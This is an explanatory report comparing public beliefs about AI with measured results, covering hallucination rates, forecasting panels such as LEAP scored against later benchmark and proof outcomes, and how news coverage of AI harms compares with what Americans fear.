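Checking beliefs about factual errors requires an answer key, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis supplies part of one. Its AA-Omniscience test puts factual questions on a broad range of topics to AI models, which can answer or decline. The firm then reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know:

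hallucination rate = wrong answers / questions the model did not answer correctly

In the autumn of 2026, this rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November with 55% and 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

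A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. The rate leaves out every question the model got right. To get the share of all questions that it answers wrongly, multiply the hallucination rate by the share it fails to answer correctly:

overall error rate = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

Two invented models show how misleading the hallucination rate can be on its own.

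| Out of 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 50 |
| Wrong | 12 | 15 |
| Declined | 8 | 35 |
| Hallucination rate | 12/20 = 60% | 15/50 = 30% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 12/92 = 13% | 15/65 = 23% |

Model A has twice the hallucination rate of Model B, yet it makes fewer errors, and a larger share of its answers are correct. GPT-6.2 Astra is somewhat like Model A. Its hallucination rate is high, but only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate in the same test. A journalist who wrote that "ChatGPT makes things up 59% of the time" would be applying a percentage to the wrong group, the same mistake that turned 5% of organizations into 5% of pilots.

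A high hallucination rate still matters because a user who asks about something obscure is likely to get a false answer instead of an admission of ignorance. Someone who asks only about well-known facts may see very few false answers, while a local historian using the same chatbot may see one every day. The test's questions aren't a random sample of what people ask, so even its overall error rate wouldn't apply directly to either of them.

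A model that declines more questions also withholds some correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* found that most leading models seldom declined, so they answered more questions but made more false statements.

No single belief about "AI" can be right for all these models. On this test, GPT-6.2 Astra usually made something up when it didn't know the answer, Claude Opus 5.5 did so about half the time, and Gemini 4 Argon usually didn't. Most people couldn't have learned this from experience, because Google had opened Argon and Carbon only to selected users when Artificial Analysis published its results. Someone who believed in October that chatbots tend to make up answers may therefore have been right about every chatbot they had used.

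### People's confidence checked against results

A few researchers have measured people's expectations and AI's performance in the same study. Steyvers and colleagues tested 301 Americans and found that they overestimated how often chatbot answers were right. Most participants knew little about the subjects of the multiple-choice questions, so they had to judge each answer mainly from the model's explanation.

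The researchers chose an unusual set of questions, with about as many answers the model was sure of as answers it was unsure of. As a result, GPT-3.5 got 55% of its questions right, PaLM 2 got 50% and a small version of GPT-4o got 63%. Someone who has learned from everyday use that a chatbot is right 85% of the time would seem overconfident by 30 points on a set of questions where it is right only 55% of the time, even if they had judged its everyday performance correctly.

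The finding that people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones is harder to dismiss. The models' confidence varied widely from answer to answer, which should, if anything, have made the task easier, but their default explanations gave people too little indication of how confident they were in each answer.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* concerns speed rather than accuracy. It reports three studies with 2,691 American participants, using 24 tasks that each took less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming five Olympic medalists. In one study, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI. Another 1,001 did the tasks, and the researchers chose at random who would use a chatbot.

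The first group expected AI to save an average of 55.7 seconds per task. It saved 7.5 seconds, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On the easier versions of the tasks, people using AI took 10 seconds longer. Participants estimated fairly well how fast people work without AI, but they expected tasks with AI to take 43 seconds when they took 86. Writing the prompt alone took 49 seconds. A better model wouldn't make people type faster, so this result may hold longer than findings about accuracy.

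Trying AI did not correct the mistake. In another of the studies, people who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of their next tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone. Those who had used AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

AI may have helped participants avoid mistakes, a benefit the researchers didn't ask them to predict. Before analyzing the times, the researchers removed incorrect and low-quality answers, which made up 4.7% of the answers from people working alone and 2.3% of those from people using AI. People may have overestimated how much time AI would save them while overlooking that it would prevent some mistakes.

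### Trust, task by task

The clearest evidence of overconfidence comes from studies that asked people to predict a particular result. Evidence of underconfidence is weaker, mainly because it comes from surveys that asked the public about AI in general.

| Question | What people thought | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this chatbot answer right? | More often than it was | Right 50–63% of the time | Too much trust, at least in older models on hard questions |
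| How much time will AI save on a very short task? | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds | Too much trust |
| How will AI affect expert programmers' speed on familiar projects? | 24% less time | 19% more time in early 2025 | Too much trust then; later results are unclear |
| Does a well-written prompt guarantee the truth? | 18% said yes | It does not | Too much trust, among a minority |
| Can generative AI produce reliable content? | 26% said no | The best model got about 98% of easy questions right | Too little trust, if people took "can" literally |
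| How often does a particular chatbot get facts wrong? | Pollsters did not ask | Results differ widely between models | Unknown |
| Does AI give good advice? | 76% of people who use it for advice trust it | No agreed measure | No answer key |

The half of Americans who lack confidence in information from AI may well be underrating the best models on simple questions. Their doubts could also be justified for the AI search summaries they see, or for difficult subjects. Nobody can tell until pollsters ask about a specific chatbot and a specific kind of question.

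There may never be a way to check a chatbot's advice on questions such as whether to leave a job, because nobody can see how the other choice would have turned out. The same is true of many political judgments, though not of facts such as the date of an election.

Health is a more promising area for comparing people's beliefs about AI with its measured performance. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists several medical tests among its evaluations, including HealthBench. Pollsters could ask people to predict how well a named chatbot would do on questions like these, then score their predictions. The Reuters Institute found that many people check health answers elsewhere, which shows caution, but without such a comparison nobody can say whether they check too much or too little.

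## Public forecasts of AI progress compared with outcomes

Forecasts are the clearest way to check whether people expect too much or too little of AI, because a good forecast gives a number and a date that can be compared with the outcome. For example, if someone predicts that the best AI model will solve half the problems in a particular mathematics test by 2030, the scores achieved by then will show whether the prediction was right. Opinions about whether a chatbot is "reliable" are harder to check because people can disagree about what the word means.

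Some forecasts give the probability of a yes-or-no event. Once the event happens or the deadline passes, the Brier score (the squared gap between the probability and the outcome) measures the forecast's accuracy. Other forecasts are about quantities, and for these people usually give a median, a number they think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. If they are well calibrated, about half of outcomes will land above their medians. Someone whose medians are usually too low is underestimating AI progress, even if they know exactly how good today's systems are.

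### Who takes part in the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same groups of people about AI roughly once a month since June 2025, in a project called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes 339 experts, who are computer scientists, economists, AI industry employees and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). It also includes 60 "superforecasters", most of whom finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Participants can win prizes for accuracy, which gives them a reason to state what they believe rather than what they hope.

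The public group was unusually diligent. Most members had already taken part in demanding research projects lasting several weeks, and the typical member spent 29 minutes on each LEAP survey. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to match the US population by age, gender, race, income, education and party, but this doesn't correct for the group's diligence. They also found that members who had forecast well in earlier studies didn't consistently expect more or less progress than those who had forecast badly. Carelessness therefore probably doesn't explain the public's answers.

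Participants also see background information before they answer, usually including the latest figure for whatever they are predicting. Someone who had learned from the news that AI was hopeless at mathematics would therefore see its current score before making a forecast. This makes LEAP a good test of how fast people expect AI to improve, but a poor test of what they already knew about it. The background information can also mislead participants. When they predicted what share of American work hours AI would assist, they read that the current share was 2%, but a later version of the same research implied about 4%.

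LEAP's researchers have had to correct one of their findings. They first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description when 2030 came. The two answers can differ a lot. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, should answer 36% (0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20).

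Some participants probably did answer the simpler question, so nobody can be sure what the 23% means. The institute corrected the wording of its report but said the main findings still stood, and titotal agreed that a problem with one question out of 18 didn't invalidate the rest. The forecasts discussed below don't depend on that question.

### Hard mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of original, mostly unpublished math problems from the research group Epoch AI. Problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from top-undergraduate to specialist level and typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. Tier 4 problems can take weeks or months. In LEAP's first survey, conducted in the summer of 2025, participants learned that the best model had solved 19% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3. They then predicted the highest score any model would reach by each of three later dates.

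| By the end of | Public's median | Experts' median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 27% | 31% | 4 points |
| 2027 | 38% | 55% | 17 points |
| 2030 | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

Superforecasters and experts gave similar answers. Participants who made high forecasts cited how quickly scores had risen on earlier tests. Those who made low forecasts often said that the fastest progress was over and that scores would level off.

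The scores kept rising. By August 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 had scored 29%, give or take 3 points, so the public's median forecast for the end of the year was probably already too low. The following month, the best score on Tier 4 was 8.3%. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the technology outlet QbitAI.

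The LEAP question covered only the easier tiers, so that result doesn't directly settle it. But a model that solves nearly all of the hardest problems should do very well on the easier ones. If it scores about as high on them, it has exceeded the public's median forecast for 2030 by almost 48 points and the experts' by almost 23, four years early. It would also have passed 93%, a score the typical expert gave AI only a one-in-four chance of exceeding by 2030. About 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90% by then, though probably not this soon.

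The public's forecasts were further off than the experts', but both groups erred in the same direction. A journalist who reported only the public's error could easily give the impression that the experts had predicted the outcome correctly.

### Proofs that came early and may count late

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved at the time of the survey. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median probability was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The public and the superforecasters gave largely similar answers.

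AI has since settled two of the problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce a singularity, a point at which the flow becomes infinitely fast. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents took 88 hours and relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. A computer check in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs, confirmed the result.

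The second proof followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) called the proof "perhaps the most momentous event in the history of modern mathematics". The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. Two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the day after the announcement, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

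Under LEAP's rules, forecasters who gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 will almost certainly turn out to be right, even if they seem badly wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution. The institute does this only after mathematicians have broadly accepted the proof and at least two years have passed since its publication in a suitable outlet, so a proof from late 2026 cannot qualify by the end of 2027.

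If the question resolves as "no", the typical expert's forecast of 10% will get a Brier score of 0.01, which is nearly perfect, while a hypothetical panelist who foresaw both proofs and said 95% would get 0.90, which is very poor. An outcome is a good test of forecasts only if forecasters and readers understand the question in the same way, and the outcome here depends on how quickly a prize committee acts as well as on what AI can do.

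The 2030 question is still open, so it is also too early to score. On 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" but predicted that reaching "rigorous human understanding" of it would be arduous. The institute, which took more than seven years to recognize the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, also defended its unhurried way of judging solutions.

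Participants' reasons were more revealing than their probabilities. Some forecasters who gave low probabilities had noticed the two-year rule, and their doubts had little to do with AI. Others argued that the problems needed deep new ideas beyond the reach of current AI, or noted that people had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Many who gave high probabilities relied on a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might need another year or year and a half. Those who gave low probabilities tended to ignore the remark or dismiss it as company talk.

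A rival of Hassabis's company produced the Navier–Stokes result about 20 months after he spoke. Distrust of company announcements made people's forecasts worse in this case, though it would have protected a reader from OpenAI's mistaken claim about Erdős problems. Mayland took Hassabis's remark seriously and gave AI a 40% chance by 2030, about twice the typical expert's figure, but put 2027 at only 2% because of the rule.

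Forecasters elsewhere were also cautious. In June 2026, the median answer to *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, was December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, and the criteria were stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

### How METR measures a time horizon

LEAP's spring 2026 survey asked about software, using the time horizons that METR publishes. To measure how long each task takes a person, METR pays human experts to attempt it, with a bonus for speed or success, and averages the times of the successful attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* specifies a geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few very slow attempts than an ordinary average would. AI models then try the same tasks, with no time limit.

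Models generally succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to this pattern, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *k* is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the chance is 80%, and it is always shorter than the 50% horizon. For example, a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a *k* of 1 has an 80% chance of success when *t/h* is one quarter. Its 80% horizon is therefore three hours, and a headline about the model could use either number.

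The 50% horizon of leading models rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling about every seven months. The pace later increased. *METR Time Horizons now 10x/year* estimated that horizons were growing tenfold each year, compared with about threefold before 2024, but forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

### Near agreement about 2026, wide disagreement after it

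Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked forecasters to predict the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year, and when a model would first complete tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. The medians in the first and third rows below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The doubling times are calculated from those medians, starting from the 1.5-hour record at the time the survey opened and using the midpoint of each predicted year.

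| | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Doubling time this implies for 2026 | 8 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Year when the 80% horizon reaches eight hours | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Doubling time this implies after 2026 | 7 years | nearly 3 years | 15 months |

On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR put the 80% horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. Since the question is about the longest horizon reached, a weaker model later in the year can't lower the answer. The public's median forecast was therefore already six minutes too low, with more than seven months left in the year. The experts' median was only 18 minutes above METR's figure, and the superforecasters' was 24 minutes above it.

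The three groups agreed about 2026 because they all knew the latest figure, which left little room to disagree. Their medians are all close to what the old seven-month doubling trend would have produced. The forecasts for eight-hour tasks depend much more on whether that trend continues. If the 80% horizon kept doubling every seven months from the Mythos figure, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

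Straight-line thinking, which underestimates compounding growth, is a common explanation for low forecasts, but it can't fully account for these. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3 hours in December adds a little over two hours a year. At that rate, a straight line reaches eight hours in the spring of 2029, but the public forecast 2037. The experts' median is also later than a straight line through their own forecast for 2026, which reaches eight hours in the second half of 2028. Only the superforecasters' answer matches a straight-line projection.

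The typical member of the public, and to a lesser degree the typical expert, seems to have expected progress to slow down sharply. They may have believed AI was nearing its limits, as many people who gave low forecasts had said about mathematics. They may also have approached the two questions differently. The first involves estimating the next point on a chart, while the second could make people imagine an AI doing a professional's full day of work, which sounds like a much larger change than going from three hours to eight.

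The measuring tool is another source of doubt. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones to keep up with the models. METR needs enough eight-hour tasks to establish that an AI succeeds on them 80% of the time. A forecaster could give a late date partly because they doubt that anyone will be able to measure the result.

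The public's 2037 isn't wrong yet, because AI progress could still stall. But it would take an abrupt change for it to be right.

### Scoring forecasts made in 2022

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed the results, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

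Four of those answers were about how well AI would do on tests. Three covered MATH, which contains competition math problems, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on dozens of subjects, and QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long texts. The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

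Superforecasters had given this Olympiad outcome a probability of 2.3%. It happened, so it counts as 1, and their Brier score is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95. AI experts had given it 8.6%, which scores (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Brier score | AI experts' probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
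| Result on MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| Result on MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25.0% | 0.56 |
| Result on QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **0.82** | **24.6%** | **0.58** |

Events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen, so one surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they aren't independent tests, because all four happened when language models improved faster than expected. The table also includes only things that happened, so someone who believed every bold prediction about AI would score well on it but much worse on questions where nothing dramatic occurred.

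Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all the subjects in the tournament. Both groups were too optimistic about clean energy, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The typical forecaster also did not beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

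The institute also gave questions to a group of educated members of the public. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical tournament participant, which is like the gap between the middle of the group and the bottom 3%. That figure covers every subject, so it doesn't measure how much the public underestimated AI in particular.

### Did the news make the public underestimate AI?

Bad journalism alone doesn't explain why the public's forecasts of AI progress in LEAP have been low. Press coverage of AI was disappointed in tone shortly before the tournament, but superforecasters, who do their own research, and experts, many of whom work on AI, also underestimated progress.

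News coverage could still explain part of the gap between the public's forecasts and the experts', as could the experts' greater knowledge or the extra time they spent on the surveys. The public expected slower progress than the experts did on most questions, but the two groups largely agreed about the Millennium Prize Problems and how much electricity AI would use. If news coverage were lowering the public's expectations of AI in general, the public's forecasts should have been lower than the experts' on those questions too.

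LEAP also gives a rough measure of how much the public's expectations changed during nine months of dramatic coverage. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked people how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale borrowed from the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between the two surveys, the news turned from talk of an AI bubble to alarm about AI's power, but the public's average rating rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

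The public therefore changed its mind least, while AI was advancing quickly. The two waves of coverage may have canceled out, or people may have had settled views that headlines couldn't shift. LEAP has no comparison group that missed the news, so its data can't show which explanation is right.

LEAP's capability questions are mostly about what the best models can do on difficult tests, such as proving theorems, which few people do in daily life. Predictions about everyday use can err in the opposite direction, as they did when people estimated how much time AI would save them on short tasks.

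## The risks the news reports and the risks people fear

Forecasts of test scores leave out most of what worries people about AI, such as lost jobs, faked videos and weaker human relationships. Predictions about those harms are harder to check against outcomes, but researchers can compare how often the news covers each one with how many people fear it. If coverage sets the public's agenda, the harms covered most often should also be among the most widely feared.

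### Which harms journalists report

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, started with 1.2 million English-language online articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept those from national news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for political leaning. They could download about a quarter of these, because paywalls and dead links blocked the rest. That left 42,853 articles from 27 countries, with 43% of the articles from the United States.

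They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o find the articles that mentioned an actual or possible negative effect of AI and summarize each one in a sentence. It found 16,312 such articles, or 38% of the total. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries into types of risk by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. An article could count toward more than one type.

| Type of risk | Examples | Share of articles reporting a harm |
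|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election fakes | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Overreliance on AI, loss of creativity or human contact | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual images, hate speech | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

Economic harms appeared in about a quarter of the articles. Existential risks appeared in so few that they could hardly have crowded out coverage of other harms in this period, which ended well before the alarm of 2026.

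The ranking omits the risk that AI will get things wrong, which matters most for beliefs about reliability. GPT-4o was bad at recognizing several types of risk, so the researchers left six of their twelve types out of the ranking. One of the six covered hallucinations and other false or low-quality output, and another included malfunctions. The hand-sorted sample gives a rough idea of what is missing. Of its 1,060 summaries, 74 were about false information or poor performance, compared with 38 about existential threats.

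In the sample, GPT-4o also overcounted every type of risk in the table except environmental risks, by 15% to 27%. The true shares of these types are therefore probably somewhat lower, but the order would stay the same. The published instructions define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently because of a copying mistake. GPT-4o still found 95% of the summaries that the researchers had put in that category, presumably because the label itself was clear enough.

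### The same news in different categories

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) also compared six countries over the same months as the global study, but with different categories. They analyzed 12,385 articles that reported a harm, using the seven types of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications. GPT-4o did much better with these categories, scoring 0.90, compared with 0.60 in the global study. The scale penalizes both missed and mistaken labels, and a perfect score is 1.

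| Type of risk | All six | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.1% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 28.9% | 34.6% | 25.2% | 44.7% |
| Malicious use, such as fraud and propaganda | 33.1% | 31.1% | 38.0% | 34.6% | 38.7% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.1% | 20.2% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 24.3% |
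| Safety failures and limitations | 19.1% | 20.1% | 18.9% | 14.8% | 14.4% | 21.4% | 18.4% |
| Misinformation, including AI errors | 19.0% | 19.5% | 18.4% | 16.4% | 21.9% | 15.4% | 18.9% |
| Privacy and security | 14.9% | 14.4% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 16.6% | 18.8% | 15.0% |
| Overreliance and loss of autonomy | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.9% | 8.2% | 9.3% | 6.4% | 8.3% |

Socioeconomic harm ranks first overall mainly because American outlets supplied 64% of the articles. Malicious use ranks first in four of the six countries. The figures for countries with fewer articles are less certain. South Africa's 44.7%, the highest in the table, comes from 206 articles in three outlets.

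The category for safety failures includes both systems too weak to do their job reliably and systems powerful enough to cause mass harm. A story about a chatbot that can't add would count, and so would one about a chatbot that could help design a weapon.

### What left- and right-leaning outlets report

Allaham and colleagues found clear differences between right-leaning and left-leaning US outlets in which AI harms they covered. Among articles that reported a harm, malicious use appeared in 43.1% of those from right-leaning outlets and 36.2% of those from left-leaning outlets. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% on the right and 24.9% on the left. Right-leaning outlets gave less attention to socioeconomic and environmental harm (25.7%, against 36.7% on the left), while both sides covered misinformation about equally.

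Right-leaning outlets reported more on discrimination than left-leaning outlets did, but the two often described different victims. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of color and that ChatGPT's training data favored the left. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that rejected applicants of color and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a false face match. Readers on both sides could conclude that AI is biased but disagree about whom it is biased against.

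On safety failures, left-leaning outlets also tended to describe AI as unreliable, for instance by reporting that users could easily get around ChatGPT's safeguards, while right-leaning outlets focused on the risk that AI might wipe out humanity. In the global study, Allaham and colleagues likewise found that existential risks appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones.

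In other ways the studies seem to contradict each other. Among North American outlets in the global study, those on the right reported "societal" risks most often (58.8%), but in the six-country study, American outlets on the right reported "socioeconomic" risks least often. The two categories differ, however. The global study's "societal" risks include political manipulation, which the six-country study counts as malicious use.

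The "right-leaning" group is also small. Three sites (Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller) supplied three-quarters of its roughly 460 American articles, so its results mostly reflect a few opinionated websites. Fox Business, *Forbes* and Fortune were in a separate "right-center" group, which reported socioeconomic harm more than any other (40.2%).

### What people fear

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October for the Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. The survey of adults took place near the end of the period that both news studies cover. The table shows how many people in each group were extremely or very concerned about four risks, next to the closest category in the American news.

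| Risk | Public | Experts | Closest category in US news | Share of US articles reporting a harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% | Misinformation | 19.5% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% | Overreliance and loss of autonomy | 9.2% |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.4% |
| Biased decisions | 55% | 55% | Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% |

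The ranking of risks by news coverage doesn't match their ranking by public concern. Job loss belongs to the category that American outlets reported most, but people feared it no more than bias or loneliness. Coverage of these four categories varied fourfold, while public concern stayed between 55% and 66%. This is partly because the question format allowed respondents to say they were very concerned about every risk, whereas editors have limited space and compete for readers' attention.

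In a June 2025 survey, 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). When an open-ended question asked those people why, their most common answer was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. In the same survey, 53% of Americans expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and 50% expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. These fears correspond to some of the less common topics in the news: cognitive risks in the global study and overreliance in the six-country study.

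The lists agree in places. Impersonation and the misuse of personal data were common worries in the 2024 survey, and malicious use was the second most common category in the American news. But the mismatch at the top of the lists is evidence against the simplest version of agenda-setting, in which people worry most about whatever they read about most. Many Americans have children who do their homework with a chatbot, or colleagues who no longer write their own emails, so they know about these uses without the news. The comparison is rough because the news sample ends eight months before the 2025 survey, and coverage of AI companions and cheating may have grown in between.

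### Danger to society, danger to oneself

In the Wisconsin survey of October 2025, Eom and colleagues asked how risky and how beneficial AI would be for society, for the average American and for the respondent personally. The table combines the top two of five answer choices.

| | High risk | High benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 48.6% | 25.5% |
| The average American | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| You personally | 24.1% | 25.3% |

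Twice as many people saw a high risk for society as for themselves. This may be because people learn about distant dangers from the media and judge personal ones from experience. Someone who has read about faked election videos but uses AI only to plan meals could see a high risk for society but not for themselves.

That explanation seems incomplete, because groups that hear more about AI don't consistently see more risk to society. Kennedy and colleagues found that 60% of Americans with postgraduate degrees had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 38% of those with no education beyond high school. In the Wisconsin survey, 48.1% of college graduates and 48.3% of people with a high school education or less saw a high risk to society. Men had heard more about AI than women but were less likely to see a high risk (45.1% against 51.0%). Only age fits the explanation, since younger adults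 had heard more about AI and saw more risk. They also use AI more, so their answers could come from experience.

The benefits people see in AI don't match the coverage well either. Most research on AI news before 2025 found it favorable on balance. If people learned about AI's effects on society from that coverage, they should have seen more benefit for society than for themselves, but the figures for the two are almost the same.

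Two other explanations don't require media influence. If AI put one worker in ten out of a job, people could reasonably call that a high risk to society but a low risk to themselves. People also tend to think that misfortune happens to others, which could explain why fewer saw a high risk for themselves than for the average American. A direct test of media influence would check whether the gap is widest among people who follow the news closely and have little experience of AI. Eom and colleagues asked about media attention, but their report doesn't include that comparison.

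### Why exaggerated fear is hard to prove

Showing that people overestimate a risk requires knowing how large it is, and for many AI harms, as with the break-in at Hugging Face, there is no base rate. News coverage can't provide one. Discrimination appeared in 13% of the articles about harm in the global study, but this doesn't mean that it accounts for 13% of the harm AI does, or that 13% of AI decisions are discriminatory.

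Waiting to see what happens is a weaker test of forecasts about rare accidents than of forecasts about test scores. Suppose one person thinks there is a 5% chance each year of an AI accident that kills a thousand people, and another thinks the chance is 1%. The first person's estimate implies a 60% chance of ten years without such an accident (0.95 to the tenth power), and the second's implies a 90% chance. Ten years without one would therefore favor the second person by odds of only 1.5 to 1. Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to test, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened.

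Some fears can eventually be checked against what happens. McClain and colleagues found that 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. The gap sometimes reversed for particular occupations, as with truck drivers, for whom 33% of the public and 62% of the experts expected fewer jobs. If the experts are right about both, the public was too worried about jobs in general and not worried enough about trucking. Even in 2044, when that period ends, economists may disagree about which job losses AI caused.

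### Can experts serve as the answer key?

In the Pew comparison, 56% of experts but only 17% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Also, 47% of experts but only 11% of the public were more excited than concerned. This gap does not establish that the public is too gloomy, because there is no outcome to check either group's view against.

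One objection is that experts have interests of their own. McClain and colleagues defined experts as people whose work related to AI and who had written papers for or presented at one of 21 AI conferences. Their salaries, grants and reputations often depend on AI, and 76% of them expected to benefit from it personally, compared with 24% of the public. They may be honest about this, but an engineer's gains from AI are a poor guide to what will happen to a cashier. People who like AI are also more likely to make a career of it.

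The experts also disagreed among themselves. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. Those figures imply that about three-quarters of the experts who answered were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall share would have been about 50% instead of 56%. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business. Since McClain and colleagues did not weight the expert answers, the 56% describes the people who replied, and a different set of conferences could have produced a different number.

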